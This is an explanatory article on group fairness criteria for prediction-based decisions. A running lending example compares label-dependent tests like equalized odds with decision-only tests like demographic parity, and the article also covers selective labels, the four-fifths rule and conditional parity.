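# Group fairness criteria that use the true label and criteria that use only the decisions

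## Decisions, true labels and base rates: the terms and a worked example

A group fairness criterion is a test of whether a decision procedure treats groups of people, such as races or sexes, fairly. Lenders, employers and courts now use statistical predictions to help make many decisions, and researchers have proposed many criteria for judging whether those decisions are fair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces this work to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to judge the fairness of educational tests by how well the tests predicted performance at school or work.

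Most group fairness tests compute a rate for each group and check whether the rates match, but they differ in which rate they use. Decision-only criteria are tests that an auditor can run with only a list of decisions and group memberships. Label-dependent criteria also require the true label, which is the recorded fact that each decision should have matched.

Both are group criteria, which concern averages, so a lender can satisfy one while treating two nearly identical applicants differently. Individual criteria, such as the one Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, require that similar people get similar chances. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a suitable measure of similarity can be hard to find.

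### A lender and its applicants

Take a lender that approves or refuses personal loans. Three facts about each applicant matter here. The decision, D, is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. The group, G, records whether the applicant belongs to one protected group or another. The true label, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if the applicant would default. (Other authors often write D as Y with a hat and G as A or S, and many call Y the "ground truth", a name that takes for granted that the record captures what the lender really cares about.)

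The lender has to decide before it knows Y. It computes a score from the income, credit history and years in the current job given in the application. The score is either an estimate of the probability of repayment or a number that rises with that probability, as the American FICO credit score does. The lender then picks a threshold t and approves everyone whose score is above t. If it lowers the threshold, the lender approves more people who will repay and, unless the score is perfect, more people who won't.

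A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay, P(Y = 1 | G = g). Its selection rate is the share who get a loan, P(D = 1 | G = g). The selection rate reflects the lender's policy, whereas the base rate is a fact about the applicants. Much of the argument over fairness criteria is about how closely the selection rate should follow the base rate.

Suppose Groups 1 and 2 each have 1,000 applicants. In Group 1, 600 would repay, and in Group 2, 300 would, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. Examples with a gap like this are common in the literature. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use an imaginary mortgage bank where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time.

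### Decisions set against labels

Suppose the lender applies an imperfect score to group 1 and approves 560 people. Each person in the group falls into one of four categories, depending on the decision and the true label.

| Group 1 | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (D = 1) | 480 true positives | 80 false positives | 560 |
| Refused (D = 0) | 120 false negatives | 320 true negatives | 440 |
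| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Three rates come out of this table:

- The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves, P(D = 1 | Y = 1). Here it is 480 out of 600, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the lender approves, P(D = 1 | Y = 0). Here it is 80 out of 400, or 20%.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of approved people who would repay, P(Y = 1 | D = 1). Here it is 480 out of 560, or about 86%.

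The denominators are easy to mix up. The 80 bad loans went to 20% of the people who would default, which is the false positive rate. They make up 14% of all approved loans, which is the false discovery rate, or 100% minus the precision. True and false positive rates divide by column totals, while precision divides by a row total.

Mitchell and colleagues observe that the choice between columns and rows reflects a point of view. An applicant who would repay wants to know how often the lender turns away applicants who would repay, which is a column question. The lender doesn't know anyone's column when it decides, so it can only ask how the people it approves will turn out, which is a row question.

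One identity ties most of these quantities together, and Bargh and colleagues build their whole analysis on it:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group 1, the selection rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which matches the 560 approvals. The selection rate depends on the base rate, so two groups with identical error rates can have different selection rates if their base rates differ.

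### The perfectly accurate policy

Suppose next that the lender has a perfect score. It approves everyone who would repay and refuses everyone else, so D = Y for every applicant. No real lender comes close to this, but the case is useful because any remaining complaint must be about something other than mistakes.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
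| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |

With a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, the identity above reduces to "selection rate = base rate". A perfectly accurate lender therefore reproduces the gap in repayment rates between the groups, in this case 30 percentage points. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* states the general result that when base rates differ, a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates.

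Hardt and colleagues think the policy is fair. They write that a decision that equals the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory", and they argue that demographic parity is seriously flawed because it forbids such a decision. They propose equalized odds instead, which compares true and false positive rates between groups and which a perfect lender always satisfies.

The case for looking only at decisions starts from the fact that an applicant from group 2 is half as likely to get a loan. Mitchell and colleagues collect several reasons why someone might consider that fact alone. The label may be wrong more often for one group than for the other. Or the label may be correct, but injustice may have caused the link between group and repayment, in which case a lender that lends only to people who will repay will pass the injustice on. In some decisions, everyone also wants the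 same outcome whatever their label, such as staying out of jail before trial, so it is natural to ask only who got it. This last reason fits lending badly, because a loan may damage the credit record of someone who can't repay it.

Everyone in this dispute has the arithmetic right. Whether the 60–30 split is objectionable depends partly on why only 300 people in group 2 would repay, and the table doesn't show why.

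The same example shows what an auditor can miss with each kind of criterion. An auditor who has the decisions and group memberships but no labels finds selection rates of 60% and 30%. She would find the same rates if the lender had refused all 300 good payers in group 2 and lent instead to 300 people who were going to default. With the labels, she can tell the two lenders apart. But if she then reports only error rates, the perfect lender passes with zero errors in both groups, and it would still pass if group 2's base rate were 3%.

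### Applicants the lender refused

The figures 600 and 300 are assumed. A real lender could not get them from its records, because it only learns whether people repay when it lends them money. For an applicant it refused, Y is whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in pretrial detention, where a court never finds out whether a defendant it detained would have been rearrested if released.

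Under the imperfect policy for group 1, the lender sees that 480 of the 560 approved applicants repaid and 80 defaulted. It doesn't know how many of the 440 refused applicants would have repaid. It can still compute the selection rate (56%) and the precision (86%), but it can only bound the other rates. If all 440 refused applicants would have defaulted, the true positive rate is 480 out of 480, or 100%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 480 out of 920, or 52%. The false positive rate could be anything from 15% to 100%, and the base rate anything from 48% to 92%. Ranges this wide make a comparison between groups nearly worthless unless the lender adds assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops the statistics of such bounds for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

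A lender cannot measure the gap in true positive rates between groups by using approved applicants only. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured this way is always zero, whatever the lender does. Everyone in the sample was approved, so the rate is 100% in both groups. They leave demographic parity out of their study because a lender can estimate it directly, without labels.

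Restricting the data to approved applicants can distort other measures too. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, used 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. Because the outcomes of the unfunded applications were unknown, they fitted models of funding and default to part of the data and used these to generate artificial decisions and outcomes for every applicant. Compared with a test on all applicants, a test on funded applicants alone understated the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and the rest. Calculating this gap doesn't require labels, so the distortion came entirely from excluding the applicants without them. However, the artificial defaults came from a model trained on funded loans, so the experiment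 is better evidence that the distortion exists than of how large it was at this bank.

In practice, the missing part of the table is often the larger part. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examines 1,839,397 applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, an American online lender, which funded 223,102 of them, or about 12%. The lowest credit score among funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications fell below it, so there are no comparable borrowers to learn from for those applicants. The amounts recorded for refused and funded applicants may also not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses the same lender's 2012 data, notes that the file on refused applicants gives the amount they asked for, while the amount on an issued loan may already have been reduced by the credit department.

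Lenders have long guessed the missing labels of refused applicants, a practice known as reject inference. These guesses can distort fairness measurements even when they are equally wrong about both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated base rate equals the average error among its refused applicants multiplied by its refusal rate. The perfectly accurate policy refuses 40% of group 1 and 70% of group 2. If a model overstates repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, the estimated base rates become 64% and 37%, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 27.

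Some statistical methods for estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid rely on a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no separate part in the lender's decision. Bücker re-examined a study he had co-written about a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. The study had used the number of months at the current address. This had almost no influence on the bank's decisions, as the method requires, but it also had almost no bearing on repayment. None of the bank's 13 characteristics met both requirements. This seems to be more than bad luck, since a bank that is trying to predict repayment will use whatever predicts it.

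The more reliable remedy is to lend to some people at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a lender that approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, against 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way. The researchers also used the random sample to check reject inference against real outcomes. Five of the nine methods they tried ranked below ignoring the refused applicants, and the best improved results only modestly. They did not break the results down by protected group. A lender that did so with a similar sample could estimate every rate defined above for each group, but it would have to absorb the losses on the loans that went bad, about two in three in Monedo's case.

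## Three questions that classify fairness criteria

The lender example suggests two ways to sort fairness criteria. An auditor needs the true labels to apply some of them and not others, and the perfectly accurate lender, with selection rates of 60% and 30%, passes some and fails others. Some complaints fit neither heading. An applicant may object to the lender's motives, or say that the lender would have approved her had she belonged to the other group, and a list of decisions and outcomes can't settle either complaint. So it takes three questions to sort the criteria:

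- Does the criterion use Y?
- Does the policy D = Y always pass, whatever the base rates?
- Does the criterion use anything that nobody can observe?

### Nine criteria and the answers

In the formulas below, E is a feature, such as income band, that someone has accepted as a legitimate reason for different treatment. S is the lender's score, and X is everything on the application except group. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) works through most of these criteria with a small hiring example.

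- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2).
- Conditional demographic parity: P(D = 1 | E = e, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | E = e, G = 2) for every value e.
- Equalized odds: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 2) for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Equal opportunity: the same equation for y = 1 only.
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = 2) for d = 0 and d = 1.
- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and both groups.
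- Overall accuracy equality: P(D = Y | G = 1) = P(D = Y | G = 2).
- Counterfactual fairness: P(D(1) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(D(2) = 1 | X = x, G = g), where D(1) and D(2) are the decisions the same applicant would have received as a member of group 1 and of group 2.
- Absence of discriminatory intent: the lender did not adopt its policy in order to disadvantage a group. This has no comparable formula, because a motive is not a rate.

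| Criterion | Uses Y? | D = Y always passes? | Uses something unobservable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |
| Conditional demographic parity | No, unless E is Y | No, unless E is Y | No |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictive parity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calibration within groups | Yes | Yes, if the score itself equals Y | No |
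| Overall accuracy equality | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Absence of discriminatory intent | No | No | Yes |

Many authors use "predictive parity" for approved applicants only (d = 1) and call the two-sided version "conditional use accuracy equality". The three questions have the same answers for both versions. An entry of "always" means whenever the rates are defined. For example, if nobody in group 2 would repay, a perfect lender approves nobody in that group, and its precision there is 0/0.

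Calibration is a property of scores, so perfect decisions don't guarantee it. Suppose a lender gives every good payer a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.6, and approves scores above 0.75. All its decisions are right, but nobody with a score of 0.6 repays, so the score is badly calibrated. The lender's score would be calibrated only if it equaled the true label Y, which is 1 for good payers and 0 for the rest.

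A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a standard model on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and compared its predictions for married or divorced men and women. It predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, which they counted as failing demographic parity. When they controlled for the amount requested, credit history, employment and age, the figures were 46% and 49%, which they counted as passing conditional demographic parity. The true positive rate was 86% for both sexes, so the model satisfied equal opportunity, but the false positive rates were 70% and 55%, so it failed equalized odds. They also treated accuracies of 68% and 71% as equal. They set no tolerance in advance, so it is unclear why a three-point gap passes and a six-point gap fails. The 15-point gap in false positive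 rates would fail under any reasonable tolerance.

### What counts as unobservable

The last column of the table separates values that can't be observed from values that are only missing. Y is missing for the applicants a lender refused, which is the selective labels problem again. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in credit card fraud detection, where a company learns whether a transaction was fraudulent only if it flags the transaction for checking. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) adds that a lender can check demographic parity on its current decisions at any time, but can usually check equalized odds only on old data for which it has labels. If the applicants have changed since then, the result may no longer hold.

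A lender can still fill this gap by approving some applicants at random, as Monedo did, if it is willing to pay for it. But no such experiment would show how a woman's application would have fared had she lived her whole life as a man. Makhlouf and colleagues' survey therefore describes most causal criteria as depending on non-observable quantities. Verma and Rubin left the results blank for all four causal definitions in their survey because they thought it impossible to test an existing model against them. An analyst can estimate the missing quantities from a causal model, but the resulting fairness assessment is only as reliable as that causal model.

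*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) classifies 34 criteria in a similar way. Of these, 19 need only observed data and 15 also need causal assumptions. The paper divides group criteria into "demography-aware" ones, which compare the distribution of outcomes, and "error-aware" ones, which compare error rates. This division is close to asking whether a criterion uses Y. Counterfactual error rates are both error-aware and causal, so a criterion can need both labels and unobservable quantities. The list does not include intent.

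A perfectly accurate lender can fail both of the unobservable criteria in the table. Suppose employers discriminate against group 2, which lowers its members' incomes and makes some of them default who would have repaid as members of group 1. The perfect lender refuses these people and would have approved them in the other group, so it violates counterfactual fairness. As for intent, a lender that wants few customers from group 2 might adopt the accurate policy precisely because it refuses 70% of them. (A later section explains how criteria of both kinds work.)

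### Why a test without labels must fail some perfect lender

D = Y can fail each criterion in the table that ignores Y. A short proof shows that this is logically necessary.

If a test ignores Y and at least one pattern of decisions fails it, then the test will fail a perfectly accurate lender in some population. The same pattern must also fail in a population that is identical in every respect the test uses, but in which everyone the lender approved would repay and everyone it refused would default. All of the lender's decisions are correct in that population, but the test still fails them because nothing it uses has changed.

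Every pattern of decisions is perfectly accurate for some possible set of labels. So if a test ignores the labels and passes every perfectly accurate policy, it passes every policy and is useless.

A perfect lender can fail even a looser test. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The perfect lender's ratio is 30 to 60, or 50%, so it fails. If regulators lowered the threshold to 40%, this lender would pass, but a perfect lender facing base rates of 60% and 20% would not. A perfect lender would break even a rule requiring at least one approval from each group if nobody in one group would repay.

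The proof also covers tests that use unobservable facts, provided they ignore Y. For example, a lender that refuses everyone in group 2 out of hostility has discriminatory intent, even if all of those applicants turn out to be bad risks.

This reasoning assumes that the labels could take any values. If someone knows that the two groups have equal base rates, every possible perfect policy has equal selection rates and so satisfies demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues' complaint that demographic parity rules out the perfect policy then does not apply. Anyone who rejects a criterion because a perfect lender could fail it should therefore be prepared to say that base rates may differ. An auditor who wants a test that no perfect lender can fail will have to obtain labels, despite the difficulties of doing so.

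### Labels are not enough

The converse does not hold: a test can use Y and still fail a perfect lender. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, propose a test with an adjustable parameter, α, between 0 and 1. For approvals and refusals, a lender passes if

|P(D = 1 | G = 1) − P(D = 1 | G = 2)| ≤ α × |P(Y = 1 | G = 1) − P(Y = 1 | G = 2)|

The gap in selection rates may be at most α times the gap in base rates. Here α is the share of the recorded gap that reflects a real difference in the trait the lender cares about, which relates to the later discussion of whether the labels are reliable.

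If D = Y, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates, so the perfect lender passes only when α = 1 or when there is no gap. In the running example, the base rates differ by 30 points. With α = 0.5, approval rates may differ by at most 15 points, so the perfect lender fails, while a lender that approves 50% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 passes. With α = 0, the label drops out of the formula, leaving demographic parity.

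This test needs the two base rates but nobody's individual label, so someone could apply it with outside estimates of how often each group repays. It also doesn't constrain who gets the loans. A lender could pass by picking 500 people from group 1 and 350 from group 2 by lottery. Because the formula compares only the sizes of the gaps, approving 35% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 would also pass. Knowing that a criterion uses Y therefore tells us little about how closely it ties the decisions to Y.

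### Bias preserving and bias transforming metrics

Wachter and colleagues classify fairness metrics by whether a classifier that gets every label right (D = Y) always passes. They call a metric bias preserving if it does and bias transforming if it does not. To test a metric, they replace the decision in its formula with the label and check whether the result is trivially true. They use "bias" neutrally, to mean any systematic preference for giving one group the favourable decision, but they go on to argue that European discrimination law gives reasons to prefer bias transforming metrics.

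They apply the definition to the 20 metrics in Verma and Rubin's survey and report that 13 are bias preserving. Of these 13, 11 have a tick in their table, including equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. The other two have an asterisk, which means that a perfect classifier satisfies them if it can reach perfect accuracy without explicitly using the protected attribute. The remaining seven metrics have a cross, including demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and counterfactual fairness.

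One asterisk marks "fairness through unawareness", which requires the lender to ignore the protected attribute. The other marks the confusingly named "causal discrimination", which requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in group. Neither uses Y, so by the argument above, some perfect lender fails each of them. For example, suppose two people submit identical applications, one from each group, and only the applicant from group 1 would repay. A lender has to use group membership to get both decisions right. The count is therefore 11 on a strict reading of "always".

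Makhlouf and colleagues don't count unawareness as a fairness criterion, because a list of predictions doesn't show whether the developers used the protected attribute. But although outsiders can't see this, anyone with access to the model can check its inputs, whereas no one can observe how a person's life would have gone if their protected attribute had been different.

Looking at the inputs can't show whether other features, such as a home address, are standing in for the missing attribute. Verma and Rubin tested for this by creating a twin of the opposite sex for each applicant. When the model had gender among its inputs, the prediction differed between twins in 8.8% of cases. When they retrained it without gender, the predictions never differed. But the twins have the same address, job and savings, so a model without gender as an input must give them the same answer however heavily it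 relies on proxies. Verma and Rubin were therefore wrong to take the result as a sign that no other feature was acting as a proxy.

The tick for treatment equality, one of the 11, is also doubtful. This criterion requires both groups to have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives. A perfect lender makes no errors, so its ratio is 0/0 in each group, and whether it passes is a matter of convention. Rewriting the condition without division, as FN₁ × FP₂ = FN₂ × FP₁, lets the perfect lender pass because both sides are 0, but it also lets a lender pass that makes no errors in group 1 and hundreds in group 2.

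The two groups' ratios also need not converge as a lender approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose a lender makes three mistakes in each group of 1,000. In group 1 it refuses two people who would repay and approves one who would default, and in group 2 it does the reverse. The ratios of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals are 2 and 0.5. Yet the lender almost satisfies equalized odds, since the true positive rates are both 99.7% and the false positive rates differ by less than 0.05 percentage points. For this metric, it seems better to leave the question about D = Y unanswered than to enter a tick.

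The name "bias preserving" may also mislead. A metric qualifies because a perfectly accurate lender satisfies it, but so can lenders with no gap in selection rates. For example, a lender that approves every applicant satisfies equalized odds. Wachter and colleagues recognise that constant decisions satisfy many of the metrics, but defend their focus on perfect accuracy because developers look for the most accurate system that passes. That is a fair description of practice, but real systems are far from perfectly accurate, and at lower accuracy the effect on the gap between groups depends on the metric.

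They take a metric's place in the other category to mean only that "other questions need to be asked", not as an endorsement. The category contains whatever is left over, so its members have less in common. They warn that a lender that blindly enforces demographic parity could lend to people who can't repay and push more of them into bankruptcy.

### Equalized odds as conditional demographic parity

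If the chosen feature E in conditional demographic parity is the true label Y, the formula becomes that of equalized odds. Wachter and colleagues use this to argue that equalized odds contains a hidden choice. It treats the label by default as the feature that justifies unequal treatment, whereas anyone using ordinary conditional demographic parity has to name that feature and defend it.

The observation also explains why the table says "unless E is Y". For any other feature, D = Y passes only if the two groups have the same base rate at each value of that feature. Suppose applicants fall into two income bands, and that 70% of the upper band and 20% of the lower band would repay, in both groups. If 800 members of group 1 and 200 members of group 2 are in the upper band, this produces the familiar totals:

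| | Upper band | Would repay | Lower band | Would repay | Total who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 800 | 560 | 200 | 40 | 600 |
| Group 2 | 200 | 140 | 800 | 160 | 300 |

Here the perfect lender approves 70% of the upper band and 20% of the lower band in each group, so it satisfies conditional demographic parity given income, even though it fails demographic parity. It satisfies the conditional criterion only because the two groups happen to have the same repayment rate within each band. If 60% of group 2's upper band repaid instead of 70%, the perfect lender would fail that criterion too.

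The choice of feature can therefore determine whether a lender is judged fair, and the lender has an incentive to choose one that makes it look good. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose that lenders publish the features they condition on and the resulting rates, so that regulators and applicants can dispute the choice. Equalized odds gives a lender less room to choose in its own favor, though the lender can still choose what to record as the label.

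### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The most common classification in the technical literature sorts fairness criteria according to which variables they require to be statistically independent. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

- Independence: D is independent of G. This is demographic parity.
- Separation: D is independent of G among people with the same Y. This is equalized odds.
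- Sufficiency: Y is independent of G among people with the same D. This is predictive parity, as defined above. Applied to scores, it requires a given score to go with the same repayment rate in both groups.

In the earlier tables of decisions against labels, separation compares columns and sufficiency compares rows. Both criteria have the same answers to the three questions, because both use Y, D = Y satisfies both, and neither uses anything unobservable. But they have opposite effects on the gap in selection rates, as a few policies for the same two groups show.

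| Policy | Selection rate, group 1 | Selection rate, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: approve 45% of each group | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| Separation: true positive rate 80%, false positive rate 20% | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| Perfect accuracy (D = Y) | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Sufficiency: approve the upper income band only | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Under separation, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The identity from the previous section then gives

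gap in selection rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

The difference in brackets can't exceed 1 in size, so the selection gap is never larger than the base rate gap. Here the selection gap is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

Sufficiency turns this around. If r₁ is the share of approved applicants who would repay, r₀ is the share of refused applicants who would, and both are the same in each group, then

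gap in base rates = (r₁ − r₀) × gap in selection rates

Now the selection gap can't be smaller than the base rate gap. The lender that approves only the upper income band has r₁ = 70% and r₀ = 20%, so the gap in repayment is 0.5 × 60 = 30 points, half the selection gap of 60 points. Yeom and Tschantz prove both inequalities in a more general form. They also show that predictive parity sets no useful upper limit on the selection gap, since a model can satisfy it while its decisions match group membership almost perfectly.

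The term "bias preserving" is therefore too coarse for some purposes. When predictions are imperfect, equalized odds typically shrinks the gap and two-sided predictive parity typically widens it. An auditor who checked only predictive parity would miss that the income-band lender approves 93% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 47% of those in group 2.

The three-way split also leaves out some criteria. Counterfactual fairness and intent fall outside it because they aren't statements about the joint distribution of D, Y and G. So does Yeom and Tschantz's test for values of α above 0. Overall accuracy equality doesn't fit either, and separation doesn't imply it. If both groups have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40%, the lender classifies 78% of group 1 and 69% of group 2 correctly, because it judges good payers more accurately than bad ones and group 1 has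 a larger share of good payers.

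## Demographic parity: comparing selection rates

Selection rates almost never match exactly in practice, so anyone who applies demographic parity needs to decide how to measure the gap between them and how large a gap is acceptable.

### The gap, the ratio and the four-fifths rule

Selection rates can be compared by their gap, P(D = 1 | G = 1) − P(D = 1 | G = 2), or by their ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher. Strict parity requires a gap of zero, and a looser version allows a gap of up to ε in either direction. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, describe both measures and quote the best-known ratio test, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group even though everyone goes through the same procedure. An employer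 that fails the test can still try to justify the practice.

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% (the perfect lender) | 30 points | 50% | Fails |
| 56% and 38% (equal error rates) | 18 points | 68% | Fails |
| 90% and 75% | 15 points | 83% | Passes |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 50% | Fails |

The difference and the ratio can disagree badly. The difference can understate a disparity when few people are selected. An employer that hires 2% of its male applicants and 1% of its female applicants has a gap of one percentage point, but a woman's chance of being hired is half a man's. The ratio can understate a disparity when most people get the favourable outcome. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 75% of another passes the four-fifths rule, but members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused (25% versus 10%). The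 difference is 15 points whether one counts approvals or refusals.

The rule's official standing is now uncertain. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In a June 9 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The National Law Review then reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

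New York City uses the same ratio in Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that screen candidates with automated tools must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

If a tool gives scores and leaves the decision to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. This can miss a gap higher up the scale. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 96%. An employer that interviews only the top 5% might still interview 7% of the men and 3% of the women, a ratio of 43%.

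### Shares of the approved and the refused

A selection rate is the share of a group's members who get the favourable decision. One can also take the people who got that decision and calculate what share of them belongs to each group. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, find this second approach in European discrimination cases and base their measure on it. Let A be the protected group's share of the people who got the favourable decision, and D̄ its share of those who did not. (They write D̄ as D, which here already means the decision.) Demographic disparity exists when D̄ is greater than A.

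Under the perfectly accurate policy, group 2 receives 300 of the 900 loans and 700 of the 1,100 refusals, so A is 33% and D̄ is 64%. The link with selection rates is simple:

share of the approved = share of applicants × group's selection rate ÷ overall selection rate

For group 2 this is 50% × 30 ÷ 45 = 33%. A group's share of the approved equals its share of applicants only if its selection rate equals the overall rate, so testing for parity by comparing shares always gives the same result as comparing rates.

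Wachter and colleagues found that European courts have also implicitly used a much more demanding test, which they call negative dominance. A claimant must show that the protected group makes up more than half of those who lose out and less than half of those who gain. This worked tolerably well in early sex discrimination cases, where the two groups were about the same size. But if a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees adopts a rule that disadvantages all 10 Black employees, it can escape the test by disadvantaging 10 white employees as well, because Black employees are then only half of those who lose out. The rule still affects 100% of one group and 10% of the other. Because the test gives small minorities less protection, Wachter and colleagues reasonably conclude that courts should replace it with demographic disparity.

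### Conditioning on income

In the earlier example with two income bands, the perfect lender had a 30-point gap overall but satisfied conditional demographic parity, because it approved the same share of both groups within each band. Likewise, group 2 makes up 33% of everyone approved and 64% of everyone refused, but it makes up 20% of both in the upper band and 80% of both in the lower band.

The most famous real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied and the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Wachter and colleagues rework the published figures for six departments, where the gap was wider, at 44% to 30%. Women made up 32% of those admitted to these departments and 46% of those rejected. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had more often applied to departments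 that rejected most applicants of either sex. Averaging the departments' figures, weighted by number of applicants, puts women at 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, which slightly favours women.

An average like this can also hide differences between departments. The department with the most applicants admitted 82% of its women and 62% of its men, and smaller differences in favor of men in two other departments partly offset this. Wachter and colleagues also caution against searching every possible feature for a disparity, since some will turn up by chance. They want the measure to show the size of a disparity and a court to decide whether that size matters.

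A court can't determine from either example whether income or department is an acceptable reason for the difference. If employers underpay members of group 2, conditioning on income removes the effect of that underpayment from the lender's results, which can then be judged fair. The lender may reply that it didn't set anyone's wages and needs borrowers who can make their payments. More data on approvals won't resolve this dispute over who should bear the consequences of someone else's discrimination.

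At the extreme, a bad choice of condition makes the test meaningless. Suppose the lender conditions on first language, and each group has a different one. There are then no applicants from different groups to compare, so the lender passes the test whatever it decides.

Using a feature may need justification even when it looks like a plain record of conduct. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, discuss a bank whose clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. Paying a week late leaves a mark on a woman's record but not on a man's. Women will then repay more reliably than men with the same recorded history. A lender that approves both at the same rate satisfies conditional parity but puts the women at a disadvantage.

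### 450 loans for each group

With a perfect score and no fairness constraint, the lender in the running example approves everyone who would repay, which is 600 people in group 1 and 300 in group 2. To satisfy demographic parity with the same total of 900 loans, it must approve 450 in each group. It then turns away 150 people in group 1 who would repay and lends to 150 people in group 2 who will default.

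| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 450 | 300 |
| Approved, would default | 0 | 150 |
| Refused, would repay | 150 | 0 |
| Refused, would default | 400 | 550 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 21% |
| Precision | 100% | 67% |

The lender now makes 300 mistakes among 2,000 applicants, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. No policy with equal selection rates can do better here, for reasons a later section explains in general form, but many do equally well. If the lender approves n people in each group, with n anywhere between 300 and 600, it refuses 600 − n good payers in group 1 and makes n − 300 bad loans in group 2. These mistakes always add up to 300, so the choice of n affects only who bears them.

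A lender will have a preference among them. In a case study of credit scores, Hardt and colleagues assume that a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have paid. At that ratio, the lender in the example would choose n = 300. It would approve the same people in group 2 as it would have without parity, and refuse 300 good payers in group 1. Group 1 would lose half its loans, and group 2 would gain nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, warn that enforcing a fairness metric can produce it.

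Because real scores are imperfect, a lender that lowers its threshold for group 2 will reach some good payers it had overlooked, along with more people who default. Hardt and colleagues' case study uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and sets thresholds for four racial groups. Demographic parity left the lender with 69.8% of the profit it could have made without constraints. Equal opportunity, which equalizes only true positive rates, left it with 92.8%, and a single threshold for everyone left it with 99.3%. Among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian applicants under the single threshold, and an easier time under demographic parity.

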